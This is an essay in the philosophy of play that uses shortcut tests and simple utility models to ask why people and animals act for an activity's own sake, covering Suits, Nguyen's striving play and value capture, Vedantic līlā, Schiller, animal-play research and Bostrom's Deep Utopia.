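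Some of Klein's points make play look like a productive means. For example, he says that players learn what they are good at, but they could also learn that from an aptitude test. His account also fits some players better than others. It could describe the motive of an adult who has thought about how to live and decides to keep Thursday evenings free for chess. The girl on the slide has no views about the good life, so in her case it can only explain why her play is valuable.

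Klein's adult still gives chess final value, but he also values it as part of something larger. Richardson (1992) offers a way to check for both motives. He reads Aristotle as holding that people would seek pleasure, virtue and reason solely for themselves, and also solely for their contribution to *eudaimonia*. If the man would play chess even while thinking it added nothing to his life as a whole, and would also make time for it solely for what it added, then either motive is enough by itself, and neither makes chess a productive means.

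### A pill and a player who stops

Suppose a tennis player can take a harmless pill that gives her exactly the pleasure she would have had on court. This is the shortcut test with pleasure as the result. Say the pleasure is worth 5 to her, the effort of playing subtracts 2, and the game has a further value v to her. Playing is then worth 5 + v − 2 and the pill 5, so she refuses the pill only if v is above 2. As with the free cable car, refusing is better evidence than accepting, provided the pill also gives her the exercise, the company and anything else she expects from playing.

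Vogler could object that this sum already treats pleasure as a separate product. On her view, a pill could supply a pleasant glow but not the enjoyment of playing tennis, since nobody would be playing, so the player would have an obvious reason to refuse it. Even a pill that made the player believe she was playing would not give her what she wanted if she wanted to play. On either view, a player who refuses a fair offer isn't using tennis just to produce a feeling.

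Someone who thinks that all players are after pleasure might reply that she refuses because the thought of a fake match upsets her. To rule that out, the offer can include a second pill that removes the upset. If she still refuses, and the objector credits her with another hidden pleasure, the theory fits anything she could do and so explains as little as the utility function that copies an agent's behaviour.

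A player who stops when the fun stops seems to support the objection more strongly. Suppose a man plays darts every Friday until he no longer enjoys it, then quits. It is natural to conclude that he wanted the fun and played darts to get it. But enjoyment could be a condition of his wanting to play without being what he plays for, just as a man who skates only while the ice is firm does not skate in order to have firm ice.

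Conditions of this kind are common. Ridge's example is a wedding ring, which its owner may value in itself, but only because of its place in the marriage. Reimer takes an example from Suits, in which a boy called Johnny plays with his mashed potatoes, dropping some on his plate to see whether they splash. Johnny has no plan and continues only as long as it is fun, but Reimer still counts this as acting for its own sake.

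To find out what the darts player wanted, we need to know what he would do next. If he wanted only pleasure, he should be just as happy with a film that is equally pleasant and no more trouble. If he wanted to enjoy darts, he might stand further from the board or look for a better opponent. We could also let him choose between a pill that gives him the pleasure without the darts and one that makes darts fun again. If both are the same trouble overall and he picks the second, he wants to play darts and to enjoy it. His w is high while he enjoys the game and falls to 0 when he doesn't, much as the composer's interest in composing depended on there being someone to listen.

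The objection therefore doesn't hold for everyone who plays for fun, but it does hold for people who want a feeling they could have had without the game, and who would take the pill if someone offered it. An office worker who plays patience only to feel relaxed is one of them. The girl on the slide might be another. Reimer thinks that riding a roller coaster for the thrill is instrumental, and a slide is not so different from a small roller coaster. If all she wants is the swoop in her stomach, sliding is a means to it. Her scramble up the chute doesn't rule this out, because she would have to get to the top either way. If a swing gave her the same swoop with no more effort and she still went back to the slide, that would be some evidence that she likes sliding itself.

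## Goals adopted for the sake of pursuing them

The girl on the slide only has to want to slide. A tennis player who plays for love of the game also needs the goal of winning, because a match is hardly worth playing unless both players try to win. She may have no other reason to care about winning. People normally choose a means because they want the end, but she seems to adopt the goal of winning so that she can play.

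### Suits's definition of playing a game

Bernard Suits gave the best-known account of this reversal in *The Grasshopper* (1978), which sides with Aesop's idle grasshopper against the hard-working ant. His short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In *Games and the Good*, Hurka and Tasioulas debate what makes games valuable. Hurka begins with Suits's full definition, which he explains mainly through golf.

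A golfer tries to get a ball into a hole in the ground. Suits calls this the *prelusory goal* (from the Latin *ludus*, a game) because people can understand it and reach it without playing golf, as a greenkeeper does by dropping a ball into the hole. The *constitutive rules* forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as carrying the ball down the fairway or moving it to a better spot. The *lusory means* are whatever the rules still allow, such as hitting the ball with a club from where it lies. Getting the ball into the hole by those means is the *lusory goal*. The golfer still tries to be efficient within the rules by taking as few strokes as possible.

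A farmer who harvests his field by hand because he can't afford a machine also uses an inefficient means. He isn't playing a game, because he would much rather have the machine. The golfer accepts her restrictions willingly because she could not play golf without them. Suits calls this willing acceptance the *lusory attitude*.

In 1907, the philosopher Hastings Rashdall had suggested a slightly different definition of sport, as overcoming difficulties simply for the sake of overcoming them. On his view, the golfer accepts the rules because they make golf hard, whereas on Suits's view she accepts them because they make golf possible. Hurka thinks Suits's definition is better because it covers a professional who plays only for money. She has no interest in difficulty, but she has to play golf to earn her living, so she accepts the rules in order to play. She therefore has the lusory attitude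 even though she treats the whole game as a means. Hurka reserves the phrase "playing in a game" for people who play at least partly for the game's own sake.

Including the professional may mean including judges too. As Ridge reports, Tasioulas objects that Suits's definition would turn criminal justice into a game. Courts aim to prevent crime, and their rules make this harder by forbidding them to punish the innocent. If judges accept those rules so that they can do justice, they seem to have the lusory attitude. A defender of Suits could answer that judges would be delighted if crime stopped and left them with nothing to do, but the professional golfer would be just as delighted to have her winnings without the golf. Rashdall's attitude excludes both, and it is hard to see how to include the golfer without the judge.

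The shortcut test alone does not distinguish the professional from a golfer who loves the game. Both refuse to drop the ball into the hole by hand, and neither wants the ball in the hole for its own sake. To tell them apart, we have to ask what they want from winning.

### Striving play

In *Games and the art of agency*, Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of play by why the player wants to win. In *achievement play*, the player wants to win for its own sake or for something that follows from winning, such as money or honour. In *striving play*, the player takes on a temporary interest in winning for the sake of the struggle. One person can do both, as when a poker player wants the money and also enjoys the contest.

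In *Games*, Nguyen describes the striving player by separating the goal of a game from the player's purpose in playing it. When a guest plays charades at a party, his goal is to win, but his purpose is to have fun. He has to try to win in order to have fun, but he doesn't have to succeed. If he competes so fiercely that everyone else is miserable, he may win and still fail in his purpose.

Nguyen calls goals of this kind *disposable ends*. Suppose some friends open a new board game and read that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. They had no interest in green tokens a minute earlier, and they would use pennies if some tokens were missing, but halfway through the game they are anxious to collect them. When the game ends, they put the tokens away and stop caring about them. An achievement player loses interest in the tokens just as quickly, because they no longer help him win, but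 a striving player also gives up the wish to win.

Striving play is not the same as playing for its own sake, because someone can adopt a goal for the sake of pursuing it and still value the pursuit as a means, like the hiker who walks for exercise. Nguyen took up racquetball with his wife partly for their health, and he had to try to win in order to get the exercise. He wanted the struggle more than the victory, but partly because it was good for him.

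Nguyen's best evidence that people can want to win only for the sake of trying comes from what he calls *stupid games*, which are fun only if people try to win, although the most fun comes when they fail. In Bag On Your Head, everyone puts a paper bag over their head and stumbles about, trying to pull the bags off the others. Players who lose their bags are out and watch the rest. The winner is the last person wearing a bag, and the best part is seeing how long it takes them to notice that they have won. In Twister, the players try to keep their balance, and the funniest moment is when they all fall over.

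He argues that people who play these games properly want to fail, or at least don't mind failing, yet must sincerely try to succeed. Falling over on purpose in Twister would spoil the joke. If everyone who tried to win did so because they valued winning, it would be odd to choose a game for its failures. So some people must be trying to win for another reason.

The argument does not show that every player of Twister is a striving player. A woman who badly wants to win might still play and laugh when she falls, because people can find their own disappointments funny. But it would be strange for her to prefer Twister to a game she usually wins. People who prefer it because they will probably end up in a heap are good evidence for striving play.

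### Why a striving player must want to win

If the struggle is what matters, it seems that a striving player should prolong it. Nguyen has a friend whose ten-year-old son did this at Monopoly. The boy was winning and enjoying himself so much that whenever his father was about to go bankrupt, the boy offered him free cash so that he could bankrupt his father again.

The hiker who did better by pacing below the summit than by reaching it had the same problem. A chess player who thought this way would avoid checkmate in a game without a clock, and would pass up a devastating move because it would make the rest of the game too easy. She would have to worry about winning too soon as well as about losing. Nguyen thinks this would keep her from ever feeling she was in the desperate struggle she wanted.

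He concludes that during the game the player must put her larger purpose out of mind and treat winning as something like a final end, much as someone who goes to bed to sleep has to stop trying to sleep.

Not every goal can be adopted for the sake of pursuing it. A man can't love someone in order to enjoy being in love, because if that is his reason, he isn't in love, even if he forgets the reason. Games differ, according to Nguyen, because absorption temporarily hides a player's reasons from her without removing them. A chess player can still say afterwards that she was trying to win because she finds chess interesting, and having that reason doesn't spoil the game.

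### Two levels

Nguyen describes the player's agency as *layered*, with a temporary agent inside the lasting one. He gives no formula, but the model of goal-directed agents used so far can represent this structure with two levels of choice.

Let g be a game, and let G(h) be the score that its rules give to a history h, say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. At the inner level, the player follows the policy that does best within the rules:

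π_g = the policy π, among those the rules of g permit, with the highest E[G(h) | π].

At the outer level, she has a history utility V(h), which measures how good the whole episode was. She chooses the game with the highest

E[V(h) | π_g],

as long as this is better than whatever else she could do with the time. V decides whether she plays and which game. It does not choose her moves.

V need not be higher when she wins. Suppose that in Bag On Your Head, losing after a real attempt is worth 5 to her, winning is worth 3, and losing on purpose is worth nothing. If she tries, she wins one time in ten, so trying is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.8. She therefore has good reason to try as hard as she can to win, even though she would rather lose after a real attempt.

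The inner level is useful only when V depends on the player's state of mind as well as on what happens on the board, so that a hard-fought game is worth less if she was secretly managing it. A history that leaves out how she chose her moves can't record this difference. If V depended only on what happened on the board, letting V choose the moves as well would always do at least as well as having two levels. For example, the boy at Monopoly, who wanted more bankruptcies, got more of them by handing out cash.

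The inner goal starts when the player accepts the rules, and it normally ends when someone wins. The outer level can also end it early. In Nguyen's examples, a fire alarm or a text from a friend in distress gives a player reason to stop. A player who cared only about winning would ignore the alarm, so part of her has to keep listening for it. She also occasionally steps back and asks whether the game is fun. Asking too often would keep her from becoming absorbed, but if she never asks, she may spend a whole evening trying to win at charades without enjoying it.

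Nguyen observes that when a group gives up on charades, winning seems pointless to the players, rather than valuable but outweighed by other considerations. He takes this as evidence that they acquired a new goal for the evening and did not merely concentrate on one they already had.

This also helps explain why someone might reach a goal and go straight back to the start. If the girl on the slide races her brother to the ladder, she wants to touch it first. Once she has, she has no reason to stay there, but her reason for racing can last all afternoon, so she may propose another race.

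### An offer to forfeit

Suppose a tennis player's opponent calls before the match and offers to forfeit. This shortcut would give the player the win without the game, so it tests why she wants to win. She should accept if she wants the prize money and refuse if she wants the struggle.

Someone might also refuse a forfeit because she wants to beat her opponent and thinks a forfeit doesn't count. She is an achievement player too, since she values the victory, but only if she earns it. Another of Nguyen's examples shows how she differs from the striving player. He and his wife are evenly matched at racquetball and are having exciting games when a professional offers free lessons to him alone. Someone who wanted to win more often would take them. Nguyen thinks he could sensibly refuse, because the lessons would spoil the games.

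Suppose the effort of playing the tennis match lowers each player's payoff by 2, and each has an even chance of winning. The player who wants the prize values a win at 10, however she gets it. The player who wants to beat her opponent values a win at 10 if she earns it and at nothing otherwise. The third player does not care who wins but values a close match at 6. Lessons would raise a player's chance of winning to nine in ten, but would make the match so one-sided that it was worth only 1 as a struggle.

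| Offer | Wants the prize | Wants to beat her opponent | Wants the struggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forfeit | accepts (10 against 3) | refuses (0 against 3) | refuses (0 against 4) |
| Free lessons | accepts (7 against 3) | accepts (7 against 3) | refuses (−1 against 4) |

An opponent who offers to forfeit learns more by making the offer before the match. During a match, even a striving player is trying to win, and a policy that counts only wins would accept. But accepting would also end the episode, so the decision belongs to the outer level, like the decision to leave when the alarm rings.

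Whether a player takes lessons can also be a misleading test. Nguyen notes that chess and Go become more interesting as players improve, so a striving player may train hard. The test works only if the lessons would make the struggle worse.

Hurka (2021), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, doubts that a striving player's interest in winning can always end when the game does. Many golfers want to face pressure, and most people feel little unless something outside the game is at stake. The golfer Lee Trevino described pressure as playing for five dollars with only two in his pocket. So a player who wants this kind of struggle may need to keep caring about winning after the game ends.

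This is a good objection to the claim that the goal always disappears afterwards, but it doesn't show that such golfers play for the money. A man who bets five dollars to make his putts more frightening might well refuse if his opponent offered to pay him and go home, because he would lose the chance to putt.

### Whether the adopted goal is real

Nguyen suggests that a striving player really has the game's goal, even though it can vanish so easily, by contrasting her with a con man who pretends to love a millionaire. The con man acts to get the money, and would drive his victim slightly mad if that helped. The player chooses her moves to achieve the game's goal. If she misses a chance to win, she has made a mistake by the standard she is using, and she feels it as one.

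Another suggestion is that the goal is make-believe. In an example by the philosopher Kendall Walton, children pretend that tree stumps are bears. They imagine wanting to escape, but instead of leaving the forest they run towards more stumps, because they really want an exciting story. A player of *Super Mario Brothers* may likewise imagine wanting to rescue a princess. But the player may also want a high score, which would be a fact about the real world, and can practise for it.

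Elijah Millgram raises the hardest objection. He argues that people can't acquire a real desire just because it would be useful. In his example, a car salesman would sell more if he were keen on moon-roofs, so he takes a pill that makes him want one. Later he loses his job, and his employer offers him a cheap moon-roof as a parting gift. Millgram thinks the salesman will turn it down once he remembers why he wanted one. Millgram concludes that the salesman never really had the desire, because he had a reason to have it but no reason to buy a moon-roof.

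If this were true in general, striving play would be impossible, since the striving player also wants to win because wanting to win is useful. Nguyen replies that the salesman benefits from his enthusiasm whether or not he ever buys a moon-roof, while the player gets the struggle only by acting on her desire to win. Her reason for having the desire is therefore also a reason to act on it. This seems to meet Millgram's objection, because a player who remembers in mid-game why she wanted to win has found no reason to stop trying.

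### When the goal takes over

The two levels work properly as long as the outer one can still reject the inner one's goal. People can lose that control through value capture. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) gives three conditions for it. First, a person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, her surroundings, often an institution, present her with an explicit version of some value, usually simpler and often a number. Third, that version comes to dominate her reasoning in the relevant part of her life, without her adapting it to herself.

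One of Nguyen's relatives went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners because they had not met their daily targets. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. His other main case draws on a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News & World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants often had to think about what sort of lawyer they wanted to become. Afterwards, most of the applicants whose online discussions Espeland and Sauder studied seemed to care directly about the rankings.

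A person can use a number as a goal without being captured by it. A woman who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy might aim for a step count because it is easier to follow from day to day. After a few months she asks whether she feels better, and drops the step count if she doesn't. The step count is her G, and feeling well is part of her V. She is captured if she starts to judge the months by her steps, so that G has replaced V and she has no standard left by which to reject G.

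Value capture is therefore related to, but different from, holding on to a game's goal after the game has ended. A golfer who sulks for a week about a lost match has kept a disposable goal too long, but he does not necessarily define a good life, or even good golf, by the score. An applicant who takes her aims from a ranking before working out her own has undergone value capture without playing a game.

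People whose values have been captured may not notice. Nguyen describes an academic who says throughout his career that he values truth and understanding, but gradually comes to judge his papers by their citations and the rank of the journal. His stated values stay the same while his way of applying them changes. Asking him what he cares about would not reveal the change, but offering him many citations for a paper he knows to be shallow might.

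Nguyen has since written a book about such scoring systems. 99% Invisible's *The Score* recounts the book's opening story, in which he grew so bored with what he was writing that he nearly left philosophy, then abandoned the metrics and followed his curiosity. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes an interview in which he describes how someone's values are rich and subtle, and then "the simplified version takes over".

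### Achievement, play or both

So far V has stood for whatever the player happens to value about an episode. Hurka, Tasioulas and Ridge disagree about what makes game-playing good for its own sake, and so about what should count toward V.

Hurka argues that good games are valuable because they are difficult. People admire achievements, and tying a shoelace is not normally one because it is too easy. He also appeals to Robert Nozick's imaginary *experience machine*, which gives people the pleasure of any activity they like by stimulating their brains. Someone on the machine may believe she is climbing Everest, but she isn't, and Hurka thinks she lacks, among other things, the good of really achieving a goal.

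Hurka offers a simple way to count this good. Suppose a player reaches one main goal by way of two lesser ones, and each of those by way of two more. Each of the seven goals is worth 1, plus 1 for every goal below it that served as a means to it. The main goal is worth 7, the two in the middle 3 each, and the four at the bottom 1 each, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected achievements would be worth only 7. The main goal can be as trivial as getting a ball into a hole, because the extra value comes from how the player reached it. Hurka adds that loving a good thing for what makes it good is itself good, so someone who plays golf because it is difficult gains that good as well.

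On this count, success still matters. A player who takes the same steps but just misses the main goal through bad luck loses 7 and has 10 left. A striving player would not usually see it that way, and might think a narrow defeat was the best match of her life.

Tasioulas thinks that play, not achievement, is the main good internal to playing games. Ridge explains that Tasioulas points to games that have little to do with achievement, such as a pensioner's weekly bingo or a football match among factory workers in their lunch break. Tasioulas also denies that difficulty is valuable in itself. His example is Joe, who spends twelve hours a day counting the blades of grass on lawns, without help, and fasts every other day. Joe gets very good at this, and it gives him a sense of fulfilment but little pleasure, yet Tasioulas sees no achievement in it worth having. If Joe counted grass for fun in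 his spare time, and others joined him for an annual contest, his skill would look more like an achievement. Tasioulas concludes that achievement needs some other good, which he calls a *framing value*, to make it valuable, and that in games this good is typically play.

Ridge agrees that achievement needs a framing value but denies that this value has to be play. By play he means doing something unscripted for the fun of it. A bored professional footballer may not be playing in that sense, but he can still make a beautiful pass, and its beauty could give his achievement its value. Play can also gain value from achievement, as when a chess player who loves the game for its difficulty and beauty wins with an elegant combination. Ridge calls this the *variable priority* view because neither play nor achievement always comes first.

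Gwen Bradford, who has written a book on achievement, agrees with Hurka that difficult feats don't need a framing value. She argues that they exercise reason and the will, and that using these capacities well is good in itself. Ridge replies that using willpower on something worthless may not be using it well. He gives the example of a man who grew his fingernails to more than 900 centimetres, which left him in constant pain and unable to open his hand. Ridge admires the man's perseverance but sees no value in the feat. People judge such cases differently, and he admits that his arguments do not settle the matter. He adds that even if Bradford is right, play or beauty could still explain why some achievements are worth much more than others.

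Ridge's view is the most plausible of the three, because bingo and a hard-fought chess final do not seem good for the same reason. He also distinguishes achievement from *engaging challenge*, which matters more for explaining why people play. Few people would say that they play chess to collect achievements, but many would say that they want an engaging challenge. A player who loses misses the achievement but may still have had all of the challenge. Playing for the challenge is very close to Nguyen's striving play.

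Nguyen emphasizes beauty, especially the beauty a player finds in her own actions. One form of it is the harmony she feels when a task demands all her ability. Hurka objects that a beginner on an easy climb can feel this harmony as fully as an expert on a hard one, so if it were the main value of climbing, beginners would have no reason to improve. This counts against treating harmony as the whole of V, but harmony could still be part of it, since a climber can enjoy climbing at her limit and also want to raise that limit.

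## Acting when nothing is needed

A chess player who wants the struggle usually gets other things from an evening's chess, such as rest or company. Suppose she is rested, has enough company, and lacks nothing else. If every action is an attempt to fill some lack, she has no reason to play. On that view, a being that lacked nothing would never act, and anyone who plays must lack something, even if they can't say what it is.

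### A creator with nothing to gain

Indian philosophers debated the most extreme case, a being with no unmet desires. The *Brahma Sutras* are a collection of aphorisms about Brahman, which the Vedanta schools regard as the ultimate reality and the cause of the world. Sutra 2.1.32 contains the objection that Brahman cannot have created the world, because anyone who acts has a motive.

The philosopher Shankara states the objection in his commentary on *The Vedanta Sutras*. Intelligent people think before they act, and they don't take on even a trivial task, let alone the creation of a world, unless it serves some purpose of their own. If creating the world served a purpose of Brahman's, Brahman would lack the self-sufficiency that scripture ascribes to it. If it served none, Brahman would not have acted. The objection also rules out the possibility that Brahman acted without any motive, as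 someone in a frenzy does, because scripture says that Brahman knows everything. Play seemed to raise the same dilemma, except that the example of motiveless behavior there was a sneeze or a twitch, and here it is madness.

Shankara's objector considers only purposes of one's own. Ramanuja, in a later commentary on the *Vedanta Sutras*, extends the objection to acting for someone else's benefit. His objector argues that a merciful being who created a world out of pity would have made an entirely happy one, but ours contains old age, death and hell.

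Sutra 2.1.33 replies that creation is *līlā*, play or sport, "such as we see in ordinary life". Shankara compares it to the way princes with no unfulfilled desires still visit places of amusement only for recreation, and to breathing, which people do simply by nature, without any further purpose.

The comparison with breathing does not help much. People breathe mostly without choosing to, and they would die if they stopped, so breathing is neither a deliberate action nor free of need. Asked why the Lord had not stayed at rest, one later commentator did answer that the Lord's nature made creation unavoidable, much as breathing is for people. But that answer does not fit the comparison with a prince at a place of amusement, because the prince could have stayed at home.

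The prince is a better example, although Shankara admits that close scrutiny might reveal "some subtle motive" even in human play. The prince may be bored. Shankara says the Lord can have no such motive because all the Lord's wishes are fulfilled. That rules out boredom, but the objector wanted to know how a being with no unfulfilled wishes could act at all. If "play" just means action without a purpose, calling creation play doesn't answer that question.

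Ramanuja gives a better answer. Shankara denies that the Lord has a purpose, but Ramanuja says that play is the Lord's purpose. He compares the Lord to a great king who rules the whole earth and plays ball only to amuse himself. Even if the king owns every ball in his kingdom, he can have a game only by playing it. Contrary to the objector's assumption, then, he can have a motive without being after some object he has not yet attained.

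In the standard model, a reason to act doesn't depend on anything being wrong with the present. An agent compares its options with one another, and adding the same number to the utility of every outcome doesn't change its choice. So although someone could object that the king has an unfulfilled wish until he plays, he only needs to prefer playing to sitting still.

"All desires fulfilled" could then mean that Brahman lacks nothing, in which case it may still value one activity more than another. Or it could mean that Brahman does not prefer any option to any other, in which case it has no reason to create a world but also no reason to rest. People tend to think of rest as what happens when there is no reason to act, because action usually tires them, but creating a world would not tire Brahman.

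Play may explain why such a being would act, but it does not justify what the being does. When a world contains so much suffering, making it for amusement seems worse than making it by mistake. According to the outline in *Brahma Sutras (Shankaracharya)*, the next three sutras address the charge of cruelty.

### Schiller's lion

The German poet and philosopher Friedrich Schiller thought that animals sometimes act without need too. In the last of his letters *On the Aesthetic Education of Man* (1795), he imagines a lion that is not hungry and has no rival to fight. It fills the desert with its roars, and its strength "rejoices in itself". He also describes an insect flitting about in the sunlight and a bird whose song is not a cry of want. Schiller writes that an animal works when privation drives it to act, and plays when it acts from an abundance of strength.

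Cassegard (2011) distinguishes two readings of Schiller's account of play. Schiller may mean that animals and people play only once they have met their material needs. Or he may be defining play as something done for pleasure, with no outside compulsion or ulterior motive. Cassegard prefers the second reading because he thinks play is often independent of material security and sometimes opposed to it.

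On either reading, surplus strength does not give the lion a reason to roar. The lion could use the same strength to run, or save it and go to sleep, so it must also like roaring. One of Schiller's examples is a tree that grows more roots, branches and leaves than it needs. He calls this play "in this material sense", but a tree doesn't act for anything, so it cannot act for the sake of the activity.

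Schiller distinguishes *physical play*, the overflow of surplus strength, from *aesthetic play*, in which the mind gives form to what it does, as when disordered leaps of joy become a dance. Elsewhere in the letters he praises the Greeks for freeing their gods from every purpose, duty and care. Those gods are idle, but Ramanuja's creator, who is equally free of need, makes a world, so freedom from need evidently doesn't settle what a being will do.

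### When animals play more, and when they play less

The philosopher Herbert Spencer later developed Schiller's idea into the theory that animals play because they have surplus energy. Groos, in *The Play of Animals* (1898), called this the most influential theory of play but thought it explained less than people supposed. The ethologist Gordon Burghardt has since proposed a broader version, *surplus resource theory*, in which animals can play when they have more resources than they need for immediate survival.

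Burghardt (2010), in *Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, recalls that he got the idea from studying reptiles, which seemed hardly to play. Most young reptiles have no parents to feed and protect them. Reptiles' metabolic rate averages about a tenth of a typical mammal's, and few can stay vigorously active for long. The resources that matter therefore include health, food, stamina, safety, free time, playmates and a varied stock of instinctive behaviour to play with.

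Much of the evidence reviewed in *Animal play and animal welfare* (Held and Špinka, 2011) fits the theory. When a colony of rhesus monkeys went short of food for 22 days, play fell to about a seventeenth of its former level. White-tailed deer fawns that got 33 per cent less milk played 35 per cent less. In *Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats* (Sharpe and colleagues, 2002), wild meerkats given extra food for four to eight weeks more than doubled their rate of play.

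Danger and pain also reduce play. Rats play less when they smell a cat, and week-old lambs play less for at least three days after castration. There is less evidence about warmth. Held and Špinka cite a study linking poor weather to less play, but what counts as poor weather depends on the animal. Gelada baboons in Ethiopia played more when there was more rain. In drier periods, they wrestled less and spent more of their play on gentler activities, such as handling objects.

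Other findings are harder to reconcile with the idea that play is simply a luxury. Kittens separated from their mothers, and so given less milk and care, play more than other kittens. The researchers suggested that a kitten that will soon have to fend for itself should play while it still can. Captive bonobos play more in the tense period just before feeding, perhaps to calm one another. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context* reports that social play among wild orangutans increased with the fruit supply at one site but not at another, and never stopped completely, even in long lean periods.

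An experiment on calves shows that animals can also play while they have an unmet need. Hendricks, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Calves fed more milk prioritise play over feeding in a hole-board test*, set out to study memory. They gave ten calves six litres of milk a day and ten others up to twelve. After sixteen hours without milk, each calf was let into an arena with fifteen buckets, four of which held milk, for up to five minutes at a time. Over repeated trials, the calves on the smaller ration became better at finding the milk. The calves on the larger ration spent more time running and, as the trials went on, more often jumped, bucked and shook their heads. They were hungry while they played, since they drank most or all of their morning meal straight afterwards.

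The calves had little room to run in their home pens, so they may have been making up for lost play. Even so, the experiment suggests that an animal's needs compete with play but do not all have to be met before it plays. Chronic hunger usually took priority over play, but a missed breakfast did not.

Surplus resources help explain when an animal can play, but not what it plays for. Ample resources may also let a taste for play survive when play has no use. In *To play or not to play?*, Auerbach, Kanarek and colleagues (2015) simulated animals that could rest or forage, and added a mutation that made some of them play. *Toward a Theory of the Evolution of Fair Play* reports that when resources were ample, play that did nothing for fitness could evolve and persist indefinitely.

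### Suits's utopia

Animals' needs always return, but Bernard Suits imagined people whose needs were permanently met. In the utopia of *The Grasshopper*, machines do all the work, nobody is short of time, and people have no quarrels to settle or wrongs to put right. Suits argues that playing games would then be the only thing worth doing. No useful task would need a human being, so anyone who still took one on would be choosing a needlessly difficult way to get its result. If they did so because they wanted to do the task, they would be playing a game.

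Hurka (2019) explains that Suits's utopians would build houses with wood and bricks because it takes skill, although they could have houses without the trouble. A carpenter today may build a house because he wants to build, or only because he wants somewhere to live. In utopia, people who only want somewhere to live have no reason to build, so the only carpenters left are those who want to do the work.

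Suits is persuasive about carpentry, but he also needs to show that everything else worth doing is a game. Strolling with a friend and listening to a song are not attempts to overcome an unnecessary obstacle. Hurka objects that achievement is not the only human good, since pleasure, understanding and love are goods too. At most, then, Suits shows that any work people still wanted to do would become a game, not that they would want to do nothing else.

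It is also unclear which games Suits's utopians could play. Christopher Yorke argues, in a paper discussed on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), that Suits's utopia is unintelligible for related reasons. One difficulty is that a competitive game usually has a loser, and a bitter loser has an unmet desire, which utopia was supposed to rule out. Suits could limit his utopians to cooperative games, or say that they are all striving players, who don't mind losing once the game is over. But to be striving players, they must sometimes have an unmet desire to win, even if only for an hour. Utopia can meet all their needs before a game starts, but the game has to give them a goal they might not reach.

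The Grasshopper doubts whether people could bear such a life. As Research Outreach describes the end of the book, he foresees that people who believe life is worthless unless they are doing something useful might vanish on learning that only games remain, or might live under an illusion of scarcity, convinced that others depended on their work. These people still want to be needed, which is impossible in a world where nobody needs anything from anyone. Their trouble is therefore not evidence that someone whose desires were all satisfied would have no reason to act.

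### Deep Utopia

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more thorough version of the same condition. He supposes that artificial intelligence has made human effort unnecessary for any practical purpose, which he calls a "post-instrumental" condition, and that people can also reshape human nature as they like. In most earlier writers' utopias, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, people still have problems but handle them better. Bostrom calls the difficulty that remains when all the others have been solved "the problem of utopia", a phrase quoted in Kirkus Reviews.

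Suits's utopians no longer have to work. In the world Bostrom describes in *Deep Utopia*, people also have no practical reason to look after themselves. Daniel S. Smith uses exercise as an example. Bill Gates doesn't need a job, but he still has to go to the gym to stay fit. Once a pill keeps people fitter than the gym does, he no longer has that reason to go. According to *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024), AI could outperform people at almost anything they might do, even for their own enrichment.

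In deep utopia, people in effect face the shortcut test for nearly everything at once. The hiker who walked only for exercise takes the pill and stays at home. The hiker who valued walking at 6 keeps walking, because no machine can do it for her. Some people might even walk more. The drawbacks of walking to the summit, time and sore feet, came to 4, so a hiker who valued the walk at only 2 never went. If time is plentiful and another pill prevents the soreness, the drawbacks might fall to 1, and then she would refuse even a free ride.

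Bostrom relies on more than people's liking for activities. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* lists several purposes he considers, including making the universe more interesting, honouring the traditions of one's elders, and receiving a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs one to do something in person. Such a gift makes a person useful again on a small scale. If a friend wants a song that you wrote yourself, a better song by a machine won't do, so there is no shortcut, just as there is none in bringing up a child.

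A reviewer quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* complains that Bostrom's book surveys possible answers but leaves its main question open. The complaint matters less here than it would for a theory of the meaning of life, because a person can have a reason to dance this evening without knowing what gives a whole life its purpose.

### Whether wanting to play is a need

When an agent's needs are met, it loses the reasons that depended on them. A woman who walks to the bakery only because she is hungry has no reason to go once she has eaten a large breakfast. A woman who also values the walk itself still has a reason to go. Final value is therefore enough to give an agent a reason to act when it needs nothing, provided that it values some activity for its own sake. An agent that valued only being well fed and safe, and was sure of staying so, would have no reason to do anything.

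If a need is any unsatisfied wish, then wanting to play is a need, but only by definition. Someone could use this definition to maintain that all action comes from need. Ramanuja's king would then need his ball game in the same sense as a starving man needs bread, and the word "need" would no longer refer to a special source of reasons.

In a narrower sense, an agent needs something only if it is worse off without it. Some young animals may well need play in this sense. Held and Špinka report that calves gallop and buck more after a period of confinement, and that piglets from barren pens play more in a new pen than piglets from more interesting ones. The space itself might excite these animals, but young rats also play more after being kept behind a wire mesh that allows some social contact with a companion but prevents play. This looks like a specific appetite for play that grows when the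 rats can't satisfy it. It doesn't follow that every player has such an appetite. A man doesn't need to play chess tonight if he would enjoy a game but would be just as content with a book if his opponent cancelled.

Boredom makes the two cases hard to tell apart, because someone who is bored has energy to spare and also lacks something to do. Suppose one king is restless, which puts him at −3, and a ball game would bring him up to 0. Another is perfectly content at 0, and the game would bring him up to 3. Each gains 3 by playing, so both play. A doctor offers each king a harmless drug that removes both restlessness and any wish to play. The drug would bring the restless king to 0, just as the game would, so he has no reason to prefer the game. The contented king refuses the drug because he would stay at 0 and miss a game worth 3 to him.

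A real king may be both restless and fond of the game, and then he too might refuse the drug. Similarly, a calf let out of a small pen may need to run and also like running for its own sake.

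## Choosing a goal that serves no need

Players can take up goals that nobody had any interest in a minute earlier, unlike the king, who already likes ball games, or the calf, who already likes running. After an hour of ordinary sliding, the girl on the slide decides to go down backwards. Gareth Wild set out to park in every space of one supermarket's car park. A golfer gets her goal from the rules of golf, but the girl and Wild chose their own goals, and neither needed the result.

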